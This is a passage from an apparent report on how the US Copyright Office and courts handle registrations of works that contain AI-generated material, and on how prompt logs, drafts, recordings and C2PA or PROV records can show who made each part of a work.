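The fourth author asked AI for character names, plot points, chapter titles and some dialogue to overcome writer's block. She then wrote the book herself and included none of the AI-generated material in the final draft. The AI may have affected her plot more than it affected Faiyaz's rhymes, but she has nothing to disclose because the Office asks only about AI-generated expression that remains in the deposit.

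### How little an entry reveals

Faiyaz and Garrett can both disclaim "some text generated by AI", though the phrase may refer to a dozen lines of verse or to a large part of a novel. Neither author has to identify the AI system, count the words it generated or say where they appear. When an audience member asked about a work that mixed human and AI artwork, Bertin said it would usually be enough to write "some AI generated artwork" on one side of the form and "some human created artwork" on the other.

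An entry need not mention AI. In the March 2023 guidance, the U.S. Copyright Office told applicants to describe the excluded content and state that artificial intelligence had generated it. But in the webinar three months later, it said that Caitlyn could tick "2D artwork" under "Material Excluded". Another invented applicant, who based a new poster on the original illustrations from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, would tick the same box. Someone reading the two entries could not tell that one artist had excluded AI-generated pictures and the other old drawings. A search of the public records for mentions of AI would miss Caitlyn's book.

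An applicant can give more detail in the "Other" spaces, each of which holds 1,800 characters, or roughly 300 words, and can continue in the note to the Office. That is enough to list the pages on which Faiyaz's couplets appear, but not to record the history of a complicated image. Jason Allen entered at least 624 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, so one "Other" space would have given him fewer than three characters for each prompt.

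The Office has deliberately kept the disclosure requirement light. Kasunic told applicants that they would "never be required" to submit a detailed spreadsheet of every use of AI. Bertin described the entry as a flag that alerts courts and the public that the work contains something the registration does not cover. They can decide what to do with that information if it ever matters.

This is a reasonable choice for copyright purposes. The boundary between Faiyaz's lines and the machine's matters only if someone copies his book, and it may not matter even then, because a rival who reprinted the whole book would be copying plenty of material that Faiyaz wrote. If the rival copied one page, a court could decide whether Faiyaz wrote what was on it. The Office also has limited capacity to check more detailed entries. Perlmutter reported that it registered 415,780 claims in the 2025 fiscal year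 and had about 450 full-time employees for all of its work.

But a flag postpones the difficult question of which parts the AI wrote, and the evidence may be gone by the time someone asks. Faiyaz could probably mark the AI couplets on the day he finishes the book. Five years later he may not remember which they were, and the registration process does not require him to keep a list. His deposit contains all the couplets, with nothing to distinguish his from the AI's.

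The lack of detail also limits what an examiner can assess. Kasunic said that when a work contains both human and AI-generated material, the Office first determines whether they can be distinguished, then whether the human part is creative enough. The examiner can do this for Caitlyn's book by separating the words from the pictures. The examiner can also see that Faiyaz's book contains enough verse for a copyright claim, but has to trust Faiyaz that he wrote most of it.

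### Whether the form identifies a human

Registration covers only material that a human created, but the register need not name that human. One of the webinar's examples was a children's textbook from the Danbury Press. The press's employees wrote the text, and the press licensed the photographs and illustrations from others. It can register the text as a work made for hire and name itself as the author, and the form does not require the writers' names.

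The Copyright Act also lets individual authors keep their names off the register. An application need not name the author if the work is anonymous or pseudonymous. It must identify a copyright claimant, but the claimant can be a company that acquired the rights from the author. An authorised agent, such as a lawyer, can certify the application. The register might therefore show a pen name, a company and a lawyer for a novel without naming the person who wrote it.

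Even if an applicant names every author, the register does not show who prompted an AI system to produce the excluded material. The form links authors only to the material they claim and has no field for that person. Caitlyn might have generated the pictures for her chapter book herself, or her publisher's art director might have done it without consulting her, but her entries would be the same. The register therefore has the least information about the pictures, where a traceability record of who chose to use AI and who accepted the results would be most useful.

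An organisation that copied this form for its own AI outputs would get a similar result. The housing agency whose AI-drafted letter gave a tenant the wrong sum, for example, could enter itself as the author, exclude "some text generated by AI" and claim the rest. The entry would be accurate, but the tenant could learn almost nothing from it about whose decision led to the mistake.

### How many works carry a disclaimer

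By the June 2023 webinar, the Office had received fewer than 100 claims for works it knew contained generative AI content. Kasunic said that most had been straightforward and that disclosure only occasionally led to a refusal. By 12 May 2026, according to Perlmutter, the Office had registered more than 7,000 claims in which the applicant disclaimed AI-generated material.

That is a large increase but a small share of all registrations. At the 2025 rate, the Office would have registered about 1.3 million claims between the March 2023 guidance and Perlmutter's testimony. Claims with AI disclaimers would be about 0.5% of that total.

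The share of registered works that involved AI is almost certainly higher. The count leaves out applicants who followed the rules but used AI only to brainstorm or to make de minimis changes, or who registered a version that predates the AI's involvement, as Hiroshi did with his memoir. It also leaves out applicants who should have disclosed AI-generated material and did not, and the Office has no figure for them. A registration without a disclaimer is therefore weak evidence that nobody used AI to make the work.

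The total also counts each claim once, whether it covers a picture book with a dozen AI-generated lines or a novel with hundreds of AI-generated paragraphs. Researchers could use the total to study how often applicants disclose AI, but not how much of the registered material AI produced.

### The record against the five questions

Of the five questions for a traceability record, a registration with an AI disclaimer is strongest on who made the claimed material and weakest on evidence.

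1. Who decided? The register usually names an author for the human contribution, though this may be a company or a pen name. It does not show who chose to use AI, who prompted it or who approved the result.
2. What did they decide? The entries describe kinds of material, such as text or artwork, and sometimes a kind of work, such as revisions or arrangement. They do not describe individual decisions. Garrett can claim his "revisions and modifications" without saying what he changed or why.
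3. Which part of the output did the decision affect? The answer is clear when the human and the AI produced different kinds of material, as in Caitlyn's book. When both wrote text, the register shows only that some of it came from each.
4. What evidence supports the entry? It rests on the applicant's word, backed by the risk of losing the benefits of registration for a knowing falsehood.
5. Who can check it? Anyone can look up the entry, which is more than most private logs allow. Checking whether it is true is much harder. A reader with both Faiyaz's registration and his book could confirm that the book contains couplets, but would have to ask him which ones the AI wrote.

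## How undisclosed AI material is found, corrected and penalised

The US Copyright Office usually accepts the facts in an application without investigating them. *When Registering Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material, It Pays to Be Truthful*, by the lawyers Chauvet and Mottahed (2025), explains that the Office makes an exception when the facts are implausible or conflict with the rest of the application, the Office's records or other information known to the Office or the public. An examiner may also use common knowledge to question a claim, as happened when press coverage of a state fair led to questions about Jason Allen's image.

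An examiner who finds an application unclear writes to the applicant, but an application that doesn't mention AI may look clear. The law firm BakerHostetler (2023) said the Copyright Office would rarely ask for more detail about what separates claimed from disclaimed material, and that such questions normally come up, if at all, when an owner tries to enforce the copyright.

### *Zarya of the Dawn*

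Kris Kashtanova wrote the text of the graphic novel *Zarya of the Dawn* and generated its pictures with Midjourney. The application named a human author and did not disclose that AI had generated the images. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the book on 15 September 2022 and later said that it had taken the application's claim to the whole work "at face value".

Kashtanova, who uses gender-neutral pronouns, announced the registration on Instagram. According to Morrison Foerster's *Copyright Office Denies Claim to Copyright in Generative AI Images*, they said in the post that they had been "open" with the Office about how they made the book. The Office disagreed. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Pilot Public Records System Mistakenly Reflects Cancellation of Registration* (2023) recounts that on 28 October, six weeks after registering the book, the Office warned Kashtanova that it might cancel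 the registration and asked for evidence of "substantial human involvement". The Office said it had acted after the social media announcement, but Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright* attributes the discovery to online press accounts.

Kashtanova's lawyer, Van Lindberg, argued that Midjourney was merely a tool Kashtanova had used to create the images. Alternatively, he argued that the book qualified as a compilation because Kashtanova had selected and arranged its text and pictures. According to Creative Commons, Kashtanova claimed to have used "hundreds or thousands" of prompts. They had also cropped the images, arranged them in panels and edited some of them in Photoshop. In January 2023, before the Office had decided, its pilot online records system mistakenly showed the registration as cancelled.

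On 21 February 2023, the Office decided that Kashtanova was the author of the text and of the selection and arrangement of the book's contents, but not of the individual images. It accepted the lawyer's statement that Kashtanova had written all of the text, according to The Fashion Law. It was stricter about the Photoshop edits. Kashtanova said they had aged a face, smoothed gradients and modified lines and shapes in one image, but the Office could not tell from this description what Kashtanova had added and what Midjourney had generated. BakerHostetler thought a copy of the unedited image would have shown the difference.

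The Office cancelled the original registration and issued a narrower one. According to Knowing Machines' *Registration of "Zarya of the Dawn"*, the new registration covers the text, as well as the selection, coordination and arrangement of that text and the AI-generated artwork. The new entry therefore mentions AI, which not every disclaimer does.

The Office corrected the entry, but it learned about the AI because Kashtanova publicly celebrated the registration, not because it examined the book. An applicant who says nothing about an obscure book runs much less risk of being caught. Even during the inquiry, the Office relied on the lawyer's word for its finding about who wrote the text.

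### Correcting an application or a registration

An applicant who realises she left out AI-generated material can correct the omission. If the Office has not yet decided on her claim, she contacts its Public Information Office, whose staff add a note to the record. The examiner sees the note and may write to ask what the human author contributed.

After registration, an applicant who did not disclose AI material can do so by filing a supplementary registration, a separate entry that corrects or adds to the first. If there is enough human authorship, the U.S. Copyright Office issues a new certificate with its own number and effective date. Both entries stay in the record, and a court can decide which date applies in a later dispute. The date can be worth a lot of money because the right to statutory damages and attorneys' fees depends on it.

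Keeping both entries would be good practice for a provenance log too. If an agency overwrote a mistaken entry about who approved a letter, nobody could see what it had first recorded or when it changed the record.

The Office has been inconsistent about older registrations. In its March 2023 guidance, it told people who had already registered works to check that they had adequately disclosed any AI-generated material, and to correct the record if they had not. Chauvet and Mottahed therefore describe the duty as retroactive. But in the June 2023 webinar, the registration official Robert Kasunic said the Office was not requiring this disclosure for works submitted before 16 March. He left the decision to the owner and suggested a correction might be most useful before a lawsuit.

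### Cancellation by the Office

The U.S. Copyright Office can also cancel a registration on its own initiative. Under its regulation *Cancellation of completed registrations*, it cancels a registration if it learns that the work is not copyrightable. It can also cancel if the work appears copyrightable but the applicant omitted essential information or gave questionable information. In either case, it first writes to the owner, who has 30 days to reply.

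The Office tries to resolve minor errors by correspondence and, if that fails, adds a note to the registration record. It may also annotate a registration for a work that mixes human and AI-generated material, to clarify what the claim covers.

The Office can use these powers only if it learns of the omission. Kasunic said that the Office was not generally reopening old registrations to check for adequate disclosure. It also generally refuses to consider cancellation requests from anyone but the claimant named on the certificate, as Chauvet and Mottahed note. A rival publisher who knows that AI wrote most of a registered novel therefore has no ordinary complaints procedure. The publisher can publicise the information and hope that the Office notices, or raise the matter in a lawsuit.

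### Losing the presumption of validity

Suppose Caitlyn, the invented author whose chapter book has AI-generated pictures, had claimed the pictures as her own and then sued someone for copying them. In the Office's view, the usual presumption in favour of a registered owner does not protect undisclosed AI-generated material, even if the certificate remains valid. Kasunic said that an owner cannot base an infringement claim on such material just because the registration survived.

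This helps the defendant less than it seems to, because the certificate is evidence that Caitlyn drew the pictures until he produces evidence that AI generated them. To do that, he has to find out how she made the book, which she already knows.

### Section 411(b) and the *Unicolors* standard

Under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, a knowing inaccuracy can put the whole registration at risk. An owner can still sue on a certificate that contains inaccurate information unless the applicant knew the information was inaccurate and the Register of Copyrights would have refused registration had she known the truth. When a party to a lawsuit alleges a knowing inaccuracy, the court must ask the Register whether it would have led to a refusal.

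In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an applicant meets the knowledge requirement only if she was "actually aware of, or willfully blind to" the inaccuracy. Wilful blindness means, roughly, deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one strongly suspects. A mistake about the law can excuse an applicant, as can a mistake about the facts. An author who sincerely did not know that she had to disclaim AI-generated verses has not knowingly misled the Office, even if a more careful author would have looked up the rule.

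Kasunic thought a court would be unlikely to find that someone who applied before 16 March 2023, when the Office announced its policy, had knowingly failed to disclose AI material. Later applicants have a weaker excuse, but the vagueness of "appreciable" still helps them. An illustrator could honestly believe that the AI-generated clouds behind her castle were too minor to disclose. A publisher that never asks its freelancers about AI may also lack actual knowledge, unless a court concludes that it avoided asking because it suspected the answer.

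Whether the Register would have refused registration is harder to decide for works that mix human and AI material. If Caitlyn had told the truth, the Office would have registered her text and excluded the pictures. She could therefore argue that her false statement affected only what the registration covered, not whether she got one.

The U.S. Copyright Office would probably reply that it has to refuse a claim that includes material the applicant cannot own, as it did when Allen would not disclaim the Midjourney image. In its brief in his case, it cited a 2018 decision upholding its refusal of an application whose claimant would not remove a claim to unprotectable text. It also cited *Oliver v. Meow Wolf*, in which a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration in 2023 because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material someone else had created. The omission was similar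 to Caitlyn's, although the case did not involve AI.

Advice the U.S. Copyright Office (2025) gave in a case about photographs is more favourable to her. The owners had registered a group of photographs as first published on 1 January 2016, but had published some of them earlier. The Office said it would have refused the photographs published earlier as part of the group and registered the rest. If a court treated Caitlyn's book the same way, she would lose the pictures, which she never had a right to claim, and keep the registration of her text.

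If the court disregarded the whole registration, she would still own the copyright in her text but could not rely on that certificate to sue. She could register again, but the new registration would have a later effective date. Knowingly making a false statement about a material fact in an application is also a crime, with a maximum fine of $2,500.

### No court ruling on omitted AI material

No court seems to have ruled in 2025 or 2026 on whether to disregard a registration because the applicant did not disclose AI-generated material. Courts have penalised other omissions. In 1991, for example, a federal court in New York declined to enforce a copyright because the owner had not explained why it failed to disclose in its application that the work was based on an earlier one.

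Courts seldom ask the Register the section 411(b) question. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Filings Under Section 411* lists 44 replies since 2009, including six between January 2025 and April 2026. One of the six is the advice about the photographs. Another, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Response of the Register of Copyrights to Request* (2026), concerns a builder's brochure whose registration allegedly failed to identify third-party text and photographs.

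The pending lawsuits over AI-assisted images may not settle the matter either. Ankit Sahni, who made *Suryast* from his own photograph, sued the Office on 8 May 2026, according to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026). Like Allen, he is challenging a refusal to register, so neither man has a certificate that a court could disregard.

### How AI use comes out in litigation

A registration is likely to receive its closest scrutiny when the owner sues for infringement. In discovery, when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, the defendant can ask how the owner made the work. The defendant has good reason to do so, because copying material that has no human author does not infringe copyright.

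As with Faiyaz's couplets, the answer matters most if someone copied only part of the work. BakerHostetler explains that if Kashtanova sued someone for copying a single picture from *Zarya*, the details of the Photoshop edits would be central. An owner who cannot identify what is protectable in the work can lose, and the firm cites *SAS Institute v. World Programming*, a 2023 appeal over software, as an example.

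A defendant may not get all the information it requests about a plaintiff's use of AI. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued Midjourney in 2025, alleging that it had infringed their copyrights in characters such as Darth Vader and Bugs Bunny. Midjourney demanded information about the studios' use of AI. Atkins (2026) reported in *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* that on 15 June 2026 a magistrate judge in California ordered the studios to produce some of it, but found the broader requests irrelevant or protected as lawyers' work product. According to Hiru News' *Midjourney demands studios reveal AI use in legal battle* (2026), the studios had to disclose information only about "consumer-facing" AI applications.

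On 29 June, Midjourney asked a district judge to review the order, arguing that there was no basis for distinguishing public-facing from internal uses (Mealey's, *Midjourney Urges 2nd Look At Movie Industry AI Use Discovery Ruling*, 2026). Judge John A. Kronstadt questioned the limits at a later hearing (Daily Journal, *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case*), but there seems to be no report of his decision.

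Grant (2026) reported in *Midjourney strikes back* that Midjourney hopes to use this information to show that the studios also train AI on other people's works. That would support its defence of fair use, an exception that permits some unlicensed copying, and its argument that the studios have "unclean hands". Midjourney is not seeking the information to test the studios' registrations. Darth Vader and Bugs Bunny were famous long before generative AI existed, so nobody is likely to suggest that AI created them.

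A defendant who disputed the authorship of a recent film would have a stronger argument for seeing internal records, because how the studio made the film would be directly at issue. Under an order limited to consumer-facing applications, he might learn about a chatbot on the studio's website but not about an image generator in its art department.

### Who gains by leaving AI out

The more AI-generated material an applicant discloses, the less of the work she can stop other people from copying. If she claims it all as her own, the examiner will probably believe her and she will gain a presumption in her favour. She is unlikely to be penalised for the false statement unless she sues someone, the defendant discovers the AI's role and the court finds that she knew she should have disclosed it.

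The risk of losing an entire registration gives some authors a strong reason to be honest. Caitlyn, for example, wrote the text of a whole book and used AI-generated pictures. She loses no rights by disclosing the pictures, because she never had any in them, but concealing them would endanger the registration of her text.

The same risk does least to deter the people who overstate their contribution the most. If someone has AI write an entire novel, the Office will refuse to register it if he tells the truth, so he has no valid registration to lose by claiming the novel as his own. If a defendant exposes the lie, he is worse off only by his legal costs and perhaps a small fine.

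Defendants partly make up for the Office's limited checking. A company facing a large damages claim can spend far more on finding out who wrote a book than the Office could spend on any one application. But it will do so only if the owner sues for enough to justify the cost. If the owner never registers the work, no examiner will look at it either.

People who fill in a provenance log would face different temptations. The housing agency that sent a tenant the wrong sum might want its log to show that an official had checked the letter, while the official might prefer to blame the AI. The tenant is unlikely to sue over one letter, so no well-funded opponent would test either account. If the agency accepted what its staff wrote and relied on lawsuits to expose mistakes, most false entries would probably go uncorrected. Someone would have to compare a sample of entries with drafts or system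 data before any dispute arose.

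## Prompt histories, drafts and edit recordings as proof of authorship

The Copyright Office does not ask applicants for a log of how they made a work, but a log may determine the outcome of a later dispute. The law firm Polsinelli, in National Law Review's *Who Owns AI-Generated Content?* (2026), warns businesses that a defendant can challenge a registration with source files, version histories and prompt logs obtained in discovery. The firm therefore advises them to keep drafts, edits and records of who selected, arranged or revised AI output.

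Creators also have a commercial reason to keep these records. Guan's *Reconstructing Originality in Human–AI Collaboration under US Copyright Law* notes that Getty Images stopped accepting AI-generated pictures from outside contributors in 2022, and that Amazon's self-publishing service requires authors to disclose AI-generated text and images. Creators who cannot specify what they contributed may find their work harder to distribute, even if nobody sues them.

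### What each kind of record can prove

A prompt history contains the user's instructions and often the system's replies. It can show how long the user worked and what result they wanted. According to the law firm blog Vondran Legal, extensive prompting proves effort and may prove creative intention, but neither is the same as authorship. Fortune (2023) reported that the Copyright Office took the same view of *Zarya of the Dawn*, giving no credit for "time and effort" spent with an image generator.

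Prompt histories are often better evidence of what the machine contributed than of what the person did. Faiyaz, the invented author who had AI supply some of his rhyming couplets, could use his saved chats to identify those lines years later. A history can also help a writer who pasted her own paragraphs into a chatbot for correction, since her version would appear before the chatbot's reply. The history would not prove that she wrote those paragraphs, because she might have generated them with another chatbot.

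Drafts and sketches made before AI was used on a work are stronger evidence of human expression. Kashtanova's hand drawing for *Rose Enigma* let the Copyright Office see which features of the finished image came from a person. For text, a series of dated drafts with abandoned passages and corrections is hard to explain unless a person wrote them, although someone determined to cheat could retype AI output and add a few false starts.

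An author who modifies AI output needs a copy of the original output. If Garrett, the hypothetical novelist who rewrote some of the AI's messages, had kept the originals, anyone could find his revisions by comparing them with the published book. The comparison would show what changed but not who or what changed it. Many editing programs now include generative tools, so an illustrator might have painted a new sleeve on a figure, or a second AI system might have generated it.

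A screen recording can show a person marking part of an image, comparing several versions of that part and keeping one, which is evidence of selection and arrangement. A recording of this kind helped secure copyright registration for *A Single Piece of American Cheese*.

### *A Single Piece of American Cheese*

Kent Keirsey made the image with software from Invoke, the AI company he founded and ran. *Cheese and AI* (Patry, 2025) describes the process in detail. Keirsey began with a short prompt that asked for fractured glass, faces in the facets, glazed brushstrokes and "spaghetti noodle hair". A second prompt listed things to avoid, such as blur. The system generated three images, and he placed one on a digital canvas.

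He then enlarged the picture and reworked it by inpainting, which regenerates one part of an image while preserving the rest. He did this more than 35 times in ten minutes. Some changes refined what was already there, and others added a third eye, melting cheese, an upper body and internal organs, all generated by the AI system.

Invoke applied for registration in August 2024, and the Office refused because the image lacked the necessary human authorship. The company replied with a time-lapse video of Keirsey at work and an explanation of his role, according to a CNET report quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on “selection, coordination, and arrangement”* (2025). Invoke also compared the image to a collage, in which an artist makes something original from pieces that other people made.

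The Office reversed its decision on 30 January 2025. In a letter quoted in *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (Winshel, 2025), it found enough human authorship in the "selection, arrangement, and coordination of the AI-generated material". The Office said it had reviewed the video, which showed Keirsey choosing components and revising his prompts. It added that similar works would need case-by-case decisions.

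The registration is narrow. Invoke (2025) said it claimed the selection, coordination and arrangement of the inpainted pieces, but not the pieces themselves. Copying only the slice of cheese would probably not infringe, but reproducing the whole composition might. Invoke is the legal author because Keirsey made the image as its employee.

Patry thought the changes were slight and that the Office reversed its decision because Invoke could show the creative choices behind them. This seems right, since the finished image was the same in August and in January, and an examiner who saw only the deposit could not have known that Keirsey had added the third eye. Winshel also concluded that the Office does not require especially extensive rearrangement.

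The Office had refused to register Jason Allen's image despite his hundreds of prompts. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog about AI and copyright, argues that the Office's distinction between prompting and inpainting is false because inpainting also relies on prompts. The blog has a point, since a prompt for a whole image can also ask for a slice of cheese on top of a head, and the system may put it there. But inpainting let Keirsey choose the spot, see the result and keep everything around it. His recording captured those choices one at a time, while Allen gave the Office only a summary of his prompts.

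The case is an imperfect guide for ordinary applicants. Invoke designed the work as a test and said it wanted to find "where the 'floor' was" for protection. It had lawyers from Cooley, a large firm, and could advertise the result to customers. Patry doubted that many applicants would have such tools and legal help throughout. No court has tested the registration in an infringement suit. Keirsey has since joined Adobe, according to TechRadar's *Adobe's legal chief calls for creator protection*. He discussed his experience registering AI-assisted work in the Copyright Alliance's *Creator Spotlight with Creative Technologist Kent Keirsey* (2026).

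Invoke used the announcement to promote a tool called Provenance Records. The tool writes the models, reference images and settings used for an image into the file's metadata, and keeps each accepted inpainted region as a separate layer. It is on by default for all Invoke users, so artists have a record of their edits even if they did not foresee a dispute.

### What a region-by-region history leaves open

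In *Who Shaped What?*, Sahni, Dierk and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a history matches people's own view of what they contributed. Twenty people edited images with Roop, an experimental tool that could suggest changes and recorded the exchanges about each region of the picture. The participants first marked the parts they credited to themselves, to the AI or to both, then looked at the recorded history.

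Eleven of them distinguished between choosing an edit and determining how it looked. One participant had decided to put a lei on a person in the picture, but the AI had chosen the flowers. Sahni and colleagues concluded that a more precise map would not necessarily separate the two contributions, because both were in the same part of the picture. Similarly, a log can show that Keirsey had the cheese added to the figure, but someone still has to distinguish its placement from its appearance.

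The amount of recorded activity could also mislead. One participant repeatedly tried to correct a road, became frustrated and accepted the AI's version. The history showed a good deal of human involvement in the road, but the participant regarded the result as mainly the AI's. Another participant, who had also made repeated corrections, felt that they amounted to "doing the heavy lifting". The number of revisions in a log may therefore not show whether a person got what she wanted or gave up.

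The histories were most useful as a check on memory. After seeing the record, six participants reconsidered what they had done or where an idea had come from. One had forgotten adding something to a car. The sessions lasted little more than an hour, so an author who has to testify about her edits five years later is likely to forget much more.

Roop's regional history also omitted some changes to the image, a gap that would matter in court. At the end of a session, participants could have the AI blend their edits into a consistent picture, which sometimes changed the lighting and contrast throughout, and the history did not include those changes. A log can thus be accurate about every edit it contains and still not account for the final image. The study shows how these records can fail, but it is weaker evidence of how often they fail, because it was small and its participants worked briefly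 on images they had been given.

### Chinese courts and proof of the creative process

Chinese courts have decided several disputes over AI-generated images according to whether the claimant could prove how the image was made. They are more willing than the US Copyright Office to treat prompts and settings as creative choices, so documenting them helps a claimant more in China.

A man named Li used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, and a blogger published it without permission. Li sued in the Beijing Internet Court, where he submitted his prompts and settings and showed how he had generated the image. Changing individual prompts or settings produced different pictures. In November 2023, the court accepted this as evidence that the image reflected his choices and ordered the blogger to pay him 500 yuan, or about $70.

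A court in Changshu, in eastern China, reached a similar result over a picture of a heart-shaped balloon on a river. The claimant had made it with Midjourney and edited it in Photoshop. During the hearing he logged into his Midjourney account, where the judges could see the successive versions. The court protected the picture but not the idea of a giant heart on the water, so the defendants were free to build a physical heart.

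A designer in Zhangjiagang lost a claim over Midjourney images of a children's chair with butterfly wings. The designer could not supply original records of the creative process or reproduce the images, and the court held that there was too little proof of a personal, original contribution. In a case publicised in 2025, the Beijing Internet Court also rejected a claim to an AI-generated picture of a cat-themed pendant. The claimant had kept no record of the original process, and the court did not accept a simulation made afterwards as a substitute.

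The two Beijing decisions can be reconciled because Li's demonstration connected a known set of inputs to the disputed image, while the later claimant could show only how someone might have made a similar picture. But a rule that favours reproducible images also favours particular software. Stable Diffusion users can save the seed and settings and run them again, whereas users of a service that changes its models or hides its settings may be unable to reproduce images they really made.

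Li's evidence would probably not have been enough in the United States, where being able to generate the same image again does not make the user its author. Li could prove that his inputs caused the image, but this did not show how much of the woman's face he had chosen.

### Engineers and AI-written code

Software companies face the same problem with "vibe coding", in which a developer describes what a program should do and lets AI write it. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that businesses are documenting their engineers' contributions, keeping people involved in high-value projects and relying more on trade secrets.

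The value of these records will depend on what they document. A note that an engineer specified the program's features and approved the result would help little, because telling programmers what to build does not make someone the author of their code. A company would do better to save the AI's version of a file alongside the engineer's revision, or to identify the parts she wrote herself.

Trade secret law avoids the difficulty because it protects valuable information that a company keeps confidential, whether or not a human wrote it. It does not protect code that the company publishes. Besides changing what they write down about the work, some businesses are keeping people on their most valuable projects, partly so that they will have a human contribution to prove.

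### Proposals to build the evidence into registration

Guan wants the Office to replace its general question about control with four more specific ones, and to credit only contributions that are perceptible in the work and supported by records. *A Single Piece of American Cheese* can illustrate the four questions.

| Dimension | Guan's definition | Possible example from Keirsey's image |
|---|---|---|
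| Conception | Specific expressive constraints and framing | Asking for faces in fractured glass |
| Orchestration | A documented procedure and repeated steering that predictably shape expression | The sequence of more than 35 inpaintings |
| Curation | Selecting, coordinating and arranging candidate material | Choosing among generated pieces and deciding where they go |
| Inscription | Substantive edits, compositing or layout that fix the final form | Combining the accepted pieces on the canvas |

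Applicants would disclose information under these headings, examiners would use a matching checklist, and certificates would carry standard notes on what is and is not protected. Such notes would be far more informative than "some text generated by AI", but they would take longer to write and check.

Guan presents the framework as applying existing law without lowering its threshold. That claim is easiest to accept for curation and inscription, which the Office already recognises. Conception is closer to an idea, which copyright does not protect. Guan tries to address this by requiring a visible link to the finished work, but faces in fractured glass are visible in Keirsey's picture and he still does not own the idea of them. Orchestration raises the question in Allen's lawsuit of whether steering a system through prompts can determine expression, and adding a heading for it to the form would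 not settle that question.

*Copyrighting Generative AI Co-Creations* (Huang, Yew and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) suggests that artists could support their claims by showing that they intended to "predict" what the system would produce. According to Sahni and colleagues, the paper also proposes preserving the history of generation, including alternatives and creative choices, as evidence of control. Suppose an illustrator sketches a room with a lamp to the left of the window, has a system generate it, and rejects four versions before one matches. The sketch shows that she had the arrangement in mind before the system drew anything, and the rejected versions show that she kept going until she got it.

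A prediction made in advance is much harder to fake than an explanation written later. But people can predict things they did not decide. An experienced user may know that a system tends to put a sunset behind a beach, and predicting the sunset correctly would not make her its author.

Danny Friedmann proposes getting the evidence from AI companies instead of applicants. The companies would give the Office a database of AI-generated products to compare with applications, so that it could assess the human intervention. Until that is possible, he would suspend protection for AI-generated products. A database could expose an applicant who submitted a raw output as her own painting, which none of the voluntary records would do. But it would require companies to hand over large amounts of customers' private work, and it would miss images made with models that people run on their own computers.

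### Records made to support a claim

Most of this evidence would come from people claiming ownership. An applicant can submit a recording of her most impressive hour and leave out the afternoon when she accepted whatever the system produced. She can add notes about her artistic intentions after a lawyer has told her which ones would support her claim. Even an automatic log depends on someone's decisions about what to include. Roop, for instance, gave the highest score for human involvement to any edit that a participant began with the brush, even if the AI had supplied all the visual detail.

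Invoke said it would keep adapting Provenance Records to the documentation that the Copyright Office requires. This is useful to its customers, but software designed to help them win registrations is unlikely to draw attention to the choices they left to the AI. Saving the original files, with dates that an outsider can verify, makes it harder for applicants to change their account of how the work was made, but it does not show what they did in another program.

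Keeping a complete record also carries a risk, because the opposing side in a lawsuit can demand it. A company that saves every prompt may create evidence that its staff wrote little of the work. Some applicants may prefer not to save their prompts, and since registration requires no log, they lose only the chance to use them as evidence.

Provenance logs kept for traceability would have the same weaknesses, but some evidence that is nearly useless for copyright would be valuable in them, most clearly the time spent. An official who changes nothing in an AI-drafted letter contributes no expression, whether they read it for ten minutes or approve it after two seconds. But a tenant who received the wrong sum would want to know how long the official had spent on her letter.

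## How software records who or what made each change

An illustrator who keeps her original files can show what a picture looked like before and after AI changed it. Some software also records the changes as she makes them and attaches the record to the finished picture. These records usually identify the program behind each change much better than they identify the person.

### Entities, activities and agents

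PROV, a model that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, has general terms for describing where something came from. In PROV, an entity is a thing, such as a document or a data set. An activity is a process that uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity.

In the example of the housing agency's faulty letter, the payment data, the standing prompt and the draft are entities. The AI system's drafting is an activity that uses the data and prompt to produce the draft. A clerk's correction is another activity, which produces the letter the tenant receives. The AI system, the clerk and the agency are agents. PROV can also record that one agent acted on behalf of another, so the agency could link the AI system to the official who set it up.

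Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, points out that PROV is deliberately general and has no categories for spelling correction, conceptual help or human review. The agency would have to add its own categories and decide how finely to divide the work. If it recorded drafting, correcting and approving the letter as one activity with several agents, the record would not show who had changed the sum.

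### How a program builds a C2PA manifest

The C2PA manifest is a more specific format for images, video, audio and documents. A camera or editing program creates the manifest and usually stores it inside the file, but can also store it separately.

The program first assembles a set of statements about the file, which C2PA calls assertions. One assertion lists the actions taken on the file. According to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a guide to version 2.4 of the format, the list must start with "created" for a new file or "opened" for an existing one. Later entries describe changes such as editing the picture or placing another image inside it. An entry can include the time of the action and the software's name and version.

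An action can also carry a source type, a standard label from the International Press Telecommunications Council, a news industry body. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* lists 16 or so of these labels, of which four matter most for work that mixes human and AI material:

- "Digital creation" means that a human made the media with non-generative tools.
- "Human edits" means that one or more people changed it with non-generative tools.
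- "Trained algorithmic media" means that an AI model generated it.
- "Composite with trained algorithmic media" means that it combines AI-generated and other material, for example because AI filled in part of a picture or extended its edges.

The labels are broad. "Human edits" replaced an older label for minor human edits, so it can cover anything from removing a speck of dust to repainting a face. Programs may also label similar work differently. In one C2PA example, an AI enhancement of an existing image carries the "trained algorithmic media" label, while in another, an AI edit that removes a tree from a picture carries the composite label.

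A program can be more precise about where a change was made. C2PA's examples include a rectangle of 415 by 390 pixels from which AI removed a tree, three paragraphs of a PDF that an AI writing assistant generated, and 14.5 seconds of video in which AI replaced a speaker's face. A record like this could mark every AI-generated couplet in Faiyaz's children's book, which his copyright registration does not do. But recording the location is optional, because some tools do not work on clearly defined regions. The marked area can also be larger than the change. In Roop, the experimental image editor, Sahni and colleagues attached each history to a whole region of the picture, including parts that looked the same as before.

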